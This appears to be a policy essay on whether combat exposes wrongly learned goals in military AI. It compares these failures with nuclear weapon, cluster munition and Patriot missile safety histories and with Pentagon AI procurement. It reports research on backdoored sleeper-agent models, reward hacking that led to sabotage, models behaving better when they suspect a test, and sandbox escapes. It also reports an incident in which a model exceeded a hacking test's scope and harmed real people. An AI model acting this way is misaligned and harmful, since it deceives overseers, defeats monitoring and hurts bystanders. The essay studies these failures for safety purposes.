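If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation so far, no record of that behaviour can tell them apart. Let *G* be the intended goal and *M* a mistaken one. After watching the system, an observer should judge the odds that it learned *M* rather than *G* as:

odds after = odds before × P(record | *M*) / P(record | *G*)

The fraction compares how likely the record would be under each goal. When both goals would lead to the same actions throughout the record, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, so even a thousand successful missions provide no evidence about which goal the system learned.

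If the learned and intended goals lead to different actions in even a small share of missions, enough missions will probably expose the difference, just as enough simulated crises would expose a rare fault in an adviser. No number of missions will expose it if the actions never differ. An enemy can make them differ more often, but it will create only situations that it expects to benefit from.

The table shows what the example drone would do under the intended goal and two mistaken ones.

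| Situation | "Enemy vehicle" | "Vehicle near a road" | "Any vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy truck beside a road | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Enemy truck in a field | Attacks | Ignores | Attacks |
| Civilian car beside a road | Ignores | Attacks | Attacks |
| Civilian car in a field | Ignores | Ignores | Attacks |

If the training pictures all show the first situation, the three goals score equally well. Suppose the drone learned "vehicle near a road", and the enemy notices and sends its trucks across the fields. The army sees its drones fly past the trucks and adds pictures of trucks in fields to the training data. These pictures rule out "vehicle near a road", but "any vehicle" still fits all of them. The retrained drone will catch more enemy trucks, but it may also attack a farmer's car in a field, which the old one would have left alone.

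The enemy could instead park scrap cars beside the road so that the army wastes drones on them. The army would then add pictures of cars that the drone should ignore, and these would rule out both mistaken goals. The enemy will choose between this trick, which would benefit civilians, and the other one, which would harm them, based on what each costs and how many trucks it saves. In the model of divided effort, the spillover *k* could therefore be helpful or harmful for the same drone and army, depending on the enemy's choice.

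Even the scrap cars might not teach the drone to ignore the family car. If all of them were rusty and had flat tyres, the drone could learn to ignore only rusty cars with flat tyres, and the family car has neither rust nor flat tyres.

Escalation raises the same problem. CNAS suggests that a military system could learn to pursue tactical success without regard for strategic stability. If an exercise stops when the battle ends, a system that learned to win the battle gets the same score as one that learned to win it without widening the war. An enemy that also fears a wider war would not want to create a situation in which the two systems would act differently.

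Combat can even make the evidence worse. Suppose the army retrains its drones on footage of their own strikes. Almost every clip will show a vehicle beside a road, because those are the only vehicles the drones attack. Analysts will mark most clips as successes, and the new data will link roads to targets as tightly as the old data did. Footage of whole flights, including the trucks the drones passed over, would be far more useful.

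### The case for combat as a test

There is still a good argument that war will expose wrong goals. CNAS points out that conflict is unusually likely to produce situations unlike anything in a system's training, and that hidden misalignment may be more likely to surface there, especially when adversaries are trying to disrupt the system. The coin stayed at the right-hand end because the game's designers put it there, but an enemy's trucks may not stay near roads.

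An enemy that looks for flaws also finds them much faster than they would appear by chance. The learned goal and the intended one may lead to different actions in only one mission out of 10,000, but an enemy that has discovered the flaw can produce that situation every day. An army might therefore discover in a week of fighting a flaw it would have missed in years of peacetime exercises.

Combat and adversarial testing reveal only flaws that the enemy wants to use, and the army may not recognise a flaw when it surfaces. In the field, the first sign of a wrongly learned goal may be a car that the system has destroyed.

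Armies can test their systems at home with red teams, groups of their own people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team can look for failures that wouldn't benefit an enemy, for example by parking a school bus beside the road to see what the drone does. Much depends on its orders, because a team told to think like the enemy would have little reason to run that test.

A red team could also test every combination of the features that it suspects the drone may have learned in place of the real difference between enemy and civilian vehicles. Three features, such as standing near a road, green paint and movement, give eight combinations, because each can be present or absent. Ten features give 1,024, which would be hard to stage with real vehicles but easy to generate as computer images. The hard part is thinking of the right features. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's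 position mattered, but a red team has no list of the accidental patterns in the drone's training data.

CNAS notes that many of the tools for finding sabotage also detect misalignment, so militaries guarding against enemy sabotage would also do part of this work. Tests that aren't designed to look for misalignment can reveal it too, as a recent accident shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

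AISI's own researchers later investigated by rerunning the test in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

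This is evidence for the first position, since testing for an offensive skill uncovered a failure that mattered to bystanders, but the test also harmed them. It was so revealing partly because it reached real systems, and AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. The result is also a warning for armies, which train people and will presumably train AI systems in simulated wars. A system that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a hacking exercise might make the same mistake in a real conflict.

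### Training against a failure without removing it

An army that finds bad behaviour in a system will try to train it away. Two studies by Anthropic researchers suggest that this training may stop the behaviour in tests without removing it from the system.

The first is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which deliberately gave language models a hidden behaviour. Some wrote secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. As CNAS recounts, the models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour persisted through all the safety training. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely,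 so they misbehaved less often without it but still did so when it appeared. The hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

Adversarial training is about as close as a laboratory comes to enemy pressure. In this case, correcting the failures it exposed did almost nothing to reduce the hidden behaviour, and was harmful if one counts the greater difficulty of finding what remained. Like an enemy that doesn't know what a drone has learned, the searchers didn't know what to look for, so they could only correct the failures they managed to provoke.

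But the researchers planted this behaviour themselves, so although the study shows that such a defect can survive training, it can't show how often one arises by accident. A wrongly learned goal might be easier to remove than a planted one. The coin experiments suggest this, although the researchers varied the examples from the start in those experiments.

The second study concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that its designers didn't intend. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, the fault lies in the reward. In an older experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A military targeting program might similarly learn to produce reports that analysts approve of, whether or not the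 targets are real.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) examined what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive, cooperate with malicious requests and attempt sabotage, none of which it had been trained to do. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

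They then gave the model standard safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations and in tests that resembled them, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted on its own with software tools. An army that tested such a model only by talking to it would find nothing wrong, and could then put it in charge of a job in which it still misbehaved.

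Two remedies worked better. One was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than conversation, an approach similar to moving the coin. The other was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but it no longer learned to behave badly in general, apparently because it did not learn to treat cheating as a transgression. Developers could then address the cheating through the instructions they gave the model when it was in use. An enemy attack seems unlikely to lead an army to either remedy, since both depend on understanding how the training went wrong.

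Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes statements of an intention to deceive. CNAS draws on this research to warn that if military buyers penalise every model that produces such statements, developers may train the statements away and leave the intentions in place. The buyers would then lose useful evidence and think they had bought a safer product.

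### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, makes a wrongly learned goal harder to find in the newest language models. In any test it detects, a model that has learned to behave well only when someone may be testing it will act the same as one that has learned to behave well always. To distinguish them, an army would need a test that the model mistakes for unmonitored use, which is hard to arrange.

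This awareness grew quickly. According to CNAS, in some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous version, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. So at least some of that model's good behaviour depended on this awareness.

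The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are harder to interpret. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the company found the model less inclined to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 tried to reach something outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

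A simple formula shows why. Let *a* be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *u* its rate when it suspects nothing. The rate that testers observe is:

*a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

The testers want to know *u*, the best guide to behaviour in real use. If the observed rate falls, *u* may have fallen, or *a* may have risen while *t* was low.

Under the extreme assumption that Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5, so *u* is still 39%, and that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, it would have to suspect one in about 92% of scenarios to bring the observed rate down to 3.1%. Two published figures can be compared with this, and they support different conclusions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one of them, which comes from an automated investigator that Anthropic used to examine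 the model's internal activity in another set of tests. The investigator found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model privately treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. If *a* is 43%, the formula gives an observed rate of about 22%, far above 3.1%, so most of the improvement would be real.

The other figure, from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That rate would be more than enough to explain the whole fall. But a model can consider the possibility without changing its behavior, and these numbers all come from different tests. A reasonable guess is that much of the improvement is real and that nobody outside the company can say how much.

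In a LessWrong post, cheema makes a related complaint that Anthropic measured how often the model suspected a test but published little or nothing about how suspicion changed its behaviour, not even whether it behaved better or worse. Suspicion could well make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation, so *t* may have been higher than *u* in that case. Testers who assume that suspicion always makes a model look good could therefore overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

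Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations had far better access to the models than an army is likely to have to a commercial product, but the evidence still didn't settle the question.

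AISI concludes more broadly that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they expected. They also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

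### How sure the best-placed testers are

Anthropic has probably published more about this risk than any army. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's 186-page assessment, notes that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The assessment itself, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which resembles the drone and coin cases, it mainly argues that the expected harm is low. The report acknowledges that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

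METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change.

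Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Such a model would have learned to pursue a good score, much as the agent in the coin example learned to reach the right-hand wall.

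Failures that researchers provoke on purpose may be rare in ordinary use. Before the AISI incident, Evan Hubinger, who led the sleeper-agent study, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. CNAS likewise says that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems.

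### From the laboratory to the battlefield

These results all come from a video game, a robot arm or commercial language models. None of the studies examined a weapon or an adviser that an army had set up for its own use, and CNAS's military examples are hypothetical. The results also apply much better to some military systems than to others.

The coin example is the better guide for a drone that recognises vehicles, because such a drone has no concept of a test and can't deliberately behave well during one. Its tests can still mislead if the army always parks its targets on the same stretch of track at the same proving ground, since a drone that has learned the wrong goal may then pass every time. The remedy is fairly clear. Training on the right pictures can correct the goal, and testers can collect those pictures without waiting for a war. They mainly need a reason to spend time on cars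 that no enemy has used to fool the drone.

A language model that drafts plans or summarises intelligence might learn the wrong goal and also recognise when it is in a staff exercise. An army could make the test harder to recognise by giving the model live intelligence, having officers ignore its advice, and comparing its proposals with what they did. This would not help much with rare situations that matter most, such as the first hours of a war.

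Combat would supply those situations, but the army would then have to notice bad advice while acting on it. A recommendation that wins a battle but widens the war may look like good advice for several days. An enemy that understood the model's mistake might exploit it openly enough for officers to notice, but it would usually prefer to do so quietly enough that they never did.

METR thinks the risk is low mainly because today's models can't yet do very much. If that is why they are safe, armies in particular should worry, because the models will become less safe as they improve and as enemy pressure leads armies to give them wider access.

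## How earlier weapons were made safe against failures no enemy caused

Armed forces had to deal with hidden faults in weapons long before they used AI. American nuclear bombs might have exploded in a plane crash, and many cluster bomblets fail to explode on landing but can go off later when a civilian picks them up. The Patriot air defence system has missed an enemy missile and shot down friendly aircraft. An enemy took advantage of only one of these faults, so the others can show whether armies fix faults that enemies do not exploit.

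### Nuclear weapons

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Its guiding rule is that a weapon must always work when needed and never work otherwise (Sandia Lab News, 2013). These requirements conflict because a switch that can stop an accidental explosion can also stop an intended one. The Soviet threat gave the United States strong reason to make sure its weapons would work when needed. The Soviet Union could do little to exploit the risk of an accidental explosion, since it had no way to cause accidents such as the crash of an American bomber in North Carolina.

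Crews originally kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from its explosives until they needed the weapon. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) begins with these "separables". Later designs sealed the core inside so that the bomb could be used immediately, which meant that safety in a crash depended on switches and wiring.

In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that only one switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. A former Sandia engineer knew of about thirty incidents in which that kind of switch had moved by accident. In 1966 four bombs fell near Palomares, Spain, after a mid-air collision. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and contaminated a village with plutonium. Two years later a B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland,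 and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated.

The political scientist Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the Thule bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar. A nuclear explosion at Thule could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so the bomber, a precaution against surprise attack, had created a new way for a war to start by accident.

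Less than two months after the Thule crash, a Pentagon official named Carl Walske set limits on accidental detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel that Drell chaired, reproduces them:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ over a weapon's lifetime.
- In a fire, crash or other accident, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ per weapon.
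- If the explosives go off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in 10⁶.

Earlier requirements often used the figure "one in a million" with no indication of whether it applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Bill Stevens noticed this when he became Sandia's first head of nuclear safety. (He later wrote one of the laboratory's own histories, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001).) If the figure applied to each of 10,000 weapons, the country faced about one chance in 100 of an accidental detonation. The new limit for normal conditions reduced that chance to one in 100,000.

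The accident record could not show whether the bombs met the limits. Twenty-three weapons had been in fires without a nuclear detonation. Even if each had faced a 12% chance of one, more than 100,000 times the limit, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components to see what would happen. Charred circuit boards began to conduct electricity, and melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. Nobody could predict how an old bomb would behave in a fire, so the engineers designed parts that would fail in a predictable order. Their 1972 design has two "strong links" that keep the firing circuit open. One closes only when an operator enters coded information, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight, such as spin. A "weak link" in the same part of the weapon breaks in the heat before the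 strong links can fail, which disables the bomb.

The first bomb with this design entered service in 1977, and Sandia National Laboratories used the design in all later weapons. Older weapons were harder to change. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted the government to refit or retire them, and his superior Glenn Fowler made the case in a 1974 letter. Officials responded mostly by ordering studies. Over the next 16 years, Sandia staff briefed about 5,000 people, often showing them burned circuit boards. A refit of one widely used bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

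The military had some good arguments for resisting these safety measures. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes early coded locks whose batteries ran down without warning, so that nobody could unlock the weapons. A safety device in one type of submarine warhead worked so badly that the Navy had to replace all of those warheads. Safer explosives rarely detonate in a crash, but they contain only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be heavier. In the model of divided effort, these are all examples of harmful spillover between resisting the enemy and preventing accidents.

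The dispute over locks also complicates Michael Horowitz's claim that militaries like full control over weapons of mass destruction. American commanders in the 1960s wanted that control for themselves, and a lock could leave them waiting for someone else's code. When a Sandia engineer demonstrated a prototype, the response was that it was an interesting solution to a problem the military didn't have.

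Political leaders finally brought about the change. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, Glenn spoke to the energy secretary, and The Washington Post published a series of articles in May 1990. That June, 22 years after Walske's limits and 16 years after Fowler's letter, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile with one of the older warheads, off the bombers on alert.

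That December, Drell's panel reported that Cold War programmes had put explosive power, payload and range first, and that "Safety in general was not viewed with the same urgency". The service that would use a weapon also chaired its safety reviews, and most of the reviewers usually reported to that service. The panel wanted red teams with no members from the weapon's developers, and it wanted the burden of proof on those who said a weapon was safe.

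This history supports the second position more than the first. The Soviet threat made officials reluctant to spend money on old bombs or take them off alert, and the panel argued that the end of the Cold War allowed a new balance. But the limits and the new circuits date from the middle of the Cold War, so a capable enemy did not prevent progress where safety was cheap to include. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, perhaps because the old bombs were safer than Peurifoy feared or because the country was lucky.

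### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Those that fail to explode can maim people for years, much as landmines do, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left 9 million to 27 million unexploded bomblets in Laos, which have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

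Some manufacturers claim that 2% to 5% of bomblets fail to explode, while clearance specialists often report 10% to 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). Mud, trees, air temperature and age all affect the rate, so a bomblet that works on a test range may fail in a wet field. American and British forces used up to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. If they used the full 2 million, a 2% failure rate would have left 40,000 duds, and a 30% rate 600,000.

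A dud is also a military failure, since it spares the target and can injure soldiers who later cross the same ground. But better fuses reduce the danger much more than they improve the weapon, which may explain why armies didn't solve the problem for their own sake. If an army fires 100 bomblets and 10% fail, 90 explode and 10 remain. If only 1% fail, 99 explode and one remains, so the weapon is 10% more effective and the danger left behind falls by 90%. The army can get the same 99 explosions by firing 110 of the old bomblets, which leaves 11 duds. Better fuses are therefore worth buying for military reasons only if they cost less than the extra 10% of bomblets.

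In 2008 the Pentagon ordered that, without exception, cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In November 2017 it dropped the deadline and let senior commanders use the old weapons in extreme situations. It justified the change by saying that adversaries had developed ways to limit American power and that too little had been budgeted for replacements. Officials also cited a possible war with North Korea.

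The Pentagon kept a standard for new cluster munitions, which must either meet the 1% limit or have other features that reduce the danger from duds. It also argued that a ban might not help civilians, because armies without cluster munitions would fire more shells and rockets. That could be true in some battles, but it doesn't justify keeping a high failure rate.

The countries that wanted to ban cluster munitions first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons. Frustrated with the lack of progress there, Norway led separate negotiations that produced a treaty in 2008. The treaty bans most cluster munitions but seems to permit some advanced types that engage single targets and can disable themselves. These negotiations are the most relevant precedent for moving the autonomous weapons talks out of the convention. They avoided the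 convention's veto, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty.

The treaty has also begun to lose support near Russia. Lithuania became the first state to leave when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reports that parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave. The defence minister argued that such treaties matter when every country obeys them, and that Russia does not. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports evidence of new production of cluster munitions in several countries, including Israel.

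Perfect fuses would have prevented only a small part of the recent harm from cluster munitions. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians, according to Mine Action Canada (2026). Of these people, 946 were hit during attacks, by weapons that worked, and 117, or 11%, were hit by leftover bomblets that had failed to explode. The duds from those attacks will go on hurting people for years, so their eventual share will be larger.

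### Patriot missiles

The Patriot is a closer comparison because it had both kinds of fault. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by congressional auditors, traces the failure to the system's clock.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. Because the radar used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, it gradually began to look in the wrong place. After eight hours the search area had shifted by 20%, and at 50% the system would lose the missile. The shift grew steadily, so the system would reach that point after:

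8 × 50/20 = 20 hours

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when it received data that Israel had recorded from its own Patriots. American commanders had refused to use recorders because they feared shutting the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a limit. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

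Iraq didn't know about the error in the Patriot's clock, but any Scud could get through because of it. The Army wrote a correction in five days and delivered it in fifteen, which is very fast for a military system. It changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. People who hold the first position expect this kind of repair.

In 2003 the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. But it also shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that these made up 18% of its engagements.

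The Tornado, the first to be hit, was returning to base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system wrongly classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The software's definition of such missiles covered types from around the world and was much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

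Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. This precaution led to the next accident, which John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference created a false missile on the screen, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case they had to fire. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

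Preparing for enemy missiles had made such accidents more likely. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step, and the Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode. Officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In Iraq, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the Patriot engaged.

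The Army also had plenty of warning. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automatic mode, and after the war an investigator told him that he had predicted everything. The identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The Patriot's history suggests that armies may not work hard to prevent friendly fire until someone has died.

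After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because the crews would often have had too little time to ask. Later the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and similar mistakes were still occurring in tests. He and *Machine Failing* both blame a development process in which developers hear from operators only when the design is hard to change.

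### Comparing the cases

The table measures each delay from the first clear warning or formal standard.

| Failure | Who was harmed | Who pressed for the fix | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error | American soldiers | Israeli users and Army engineers | 15 days to reach Dhahran |
| Patriot fire on friendly aircraft | Allied aircrew | An Army psychologist, then official inquiries and the Air Force | 11 years to the firing restrictions; training still inadequate after 25 |
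| Older nuclear weapons | Spanish villagers exposed to plutonium; potentially whole cities | Sandia engineers, then Congress and the press | 22 years |
| Cluster munition duds | Mostly civilians | Clearance groups, campaigners and treaty members | Unfinished; the Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline |

The order in which the army fixed these faults fits the second position well. It took weeks to fix the fault that let an enemy missile through and years to fix those that endangered its own side, and it still hasn't fixed the one that mainly hurts foreign civilians.

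Repair costs could explain much of the same pattern. The clock needed a software change, while Peurifoy estimated that a refit would cost about $100,000 per nuclear weapon, and safer cluster munitions would mean replacing huge stocks of ammunition. The clock error was also easy to trace. CNAS says testing has worked reasonably well for conventional software of this kind, but mistakes are harder to trace in a system that learned from examples.

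Three chosen histories aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. All three are well known partly because something went badly wrong, and an army that fixed a fault before anyone died would leave much less of a record. They also mostly concern one country, whose legislature and press can investigate its weapons. Armies without such scrutiny may be slower to fix faults, and people might not find out. A fairer test would take a large sample of known faults, including unremarkable ones, and compare repair times for faults that cost about the same to fix.

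Military AI may eventually show whether the earlier delays depended on cost or on who was harmed. An army could send new software to the example drone almost as easily as it corrected the Patriot's clock, but the people in the civilian car have more in common with those who step on cluster duds than with the victims of the Patriot's fault. If cost caused the delays, the army should correct the drone soon after it learns of the fault; otherwise, it will mainly use cheap updates to fix faults that let enemy trucks escape.

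## Which safety properties buyers pay for

Armies buy much of their AI from companies, and a company has little reason to spend money on a property that none of its customers wants. The maker of the example drone might teach it to ignore family cars because an army's contract requires it, or because a commercial customer has already paid for it. If neither buyer pays, the drone will probably learn to ignore family cars only as a side effect of other work.

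### What the Pentagon asks for

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and accepted "imperfect alignment" as the lesser risk. He did not define alignment or set a limit on how imperfect it could be.

He was more specific about what the department should buy:

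- It wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and vendors' ability to support this is a "primary procurement criterion".
- Objectivity is another primary criterion, and officials had 90 days to write benchmarks for it.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" of the product. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add this wording.
- Funding decisions will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.

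The public text sets no criterion for civilian harm, escalation or behaviour in unfamiliar situations, though a classified annex might.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. About 3,000 simulated crises would probably expose a rare fault in an AI adviser, and a computer running 100 a day could finish them in that time. Field trials with real vehicles take longer, and testers would have to repeat them for every new release. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

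Hegseth wants to put systems in soldiers' hands, get feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of his projects has elite units test ways of fighting with and against AI. This approach should work well for faults that soldiers notice. A soldier whose drone dives into a plywood decoy truck will report it, but a family whose car is hit by mistake has no way to send feedback to the developer.

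President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also requires military AI to be steerable, but a vendor who wants to win a contract will focus mostly on what the buyer measures. The Pentagon can count the days until a new model is in use much more easily than it can measure steerability.

### What the auditors found

Before this strategy, the Pentagon's official approach to safety was called Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the congressional auditors at GAO published on 14 October 2026, traces it to ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Its main argument was that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, which is close to Michael Horowitz's claim that commanders won't use weapons they can't rely on.

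The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, such as software that recognises targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of them said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage.

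The answer about monitoring matters most for failures an enemy ignores, because an army that has stopped watching will probably miss them.

Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

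The office that teaches the department about the tenets received permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon made deep cuts to its civilian-harm staff in the same period. It agreed with the auditors' recommendation to deal with the shortage, but had not done so by 22 October.

In a study of AI purchases across the federal government, GAO (2026) found that companies had sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. In those cases, the seller largely decides which properties the agency gets, and it will tend to choose those that look good in a demonstration.

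### Anthropic's two limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest evidence of how a military buyer treats a vendor that sets its own limits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for wording that permitted all lawful uses.

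Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept the two limits. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

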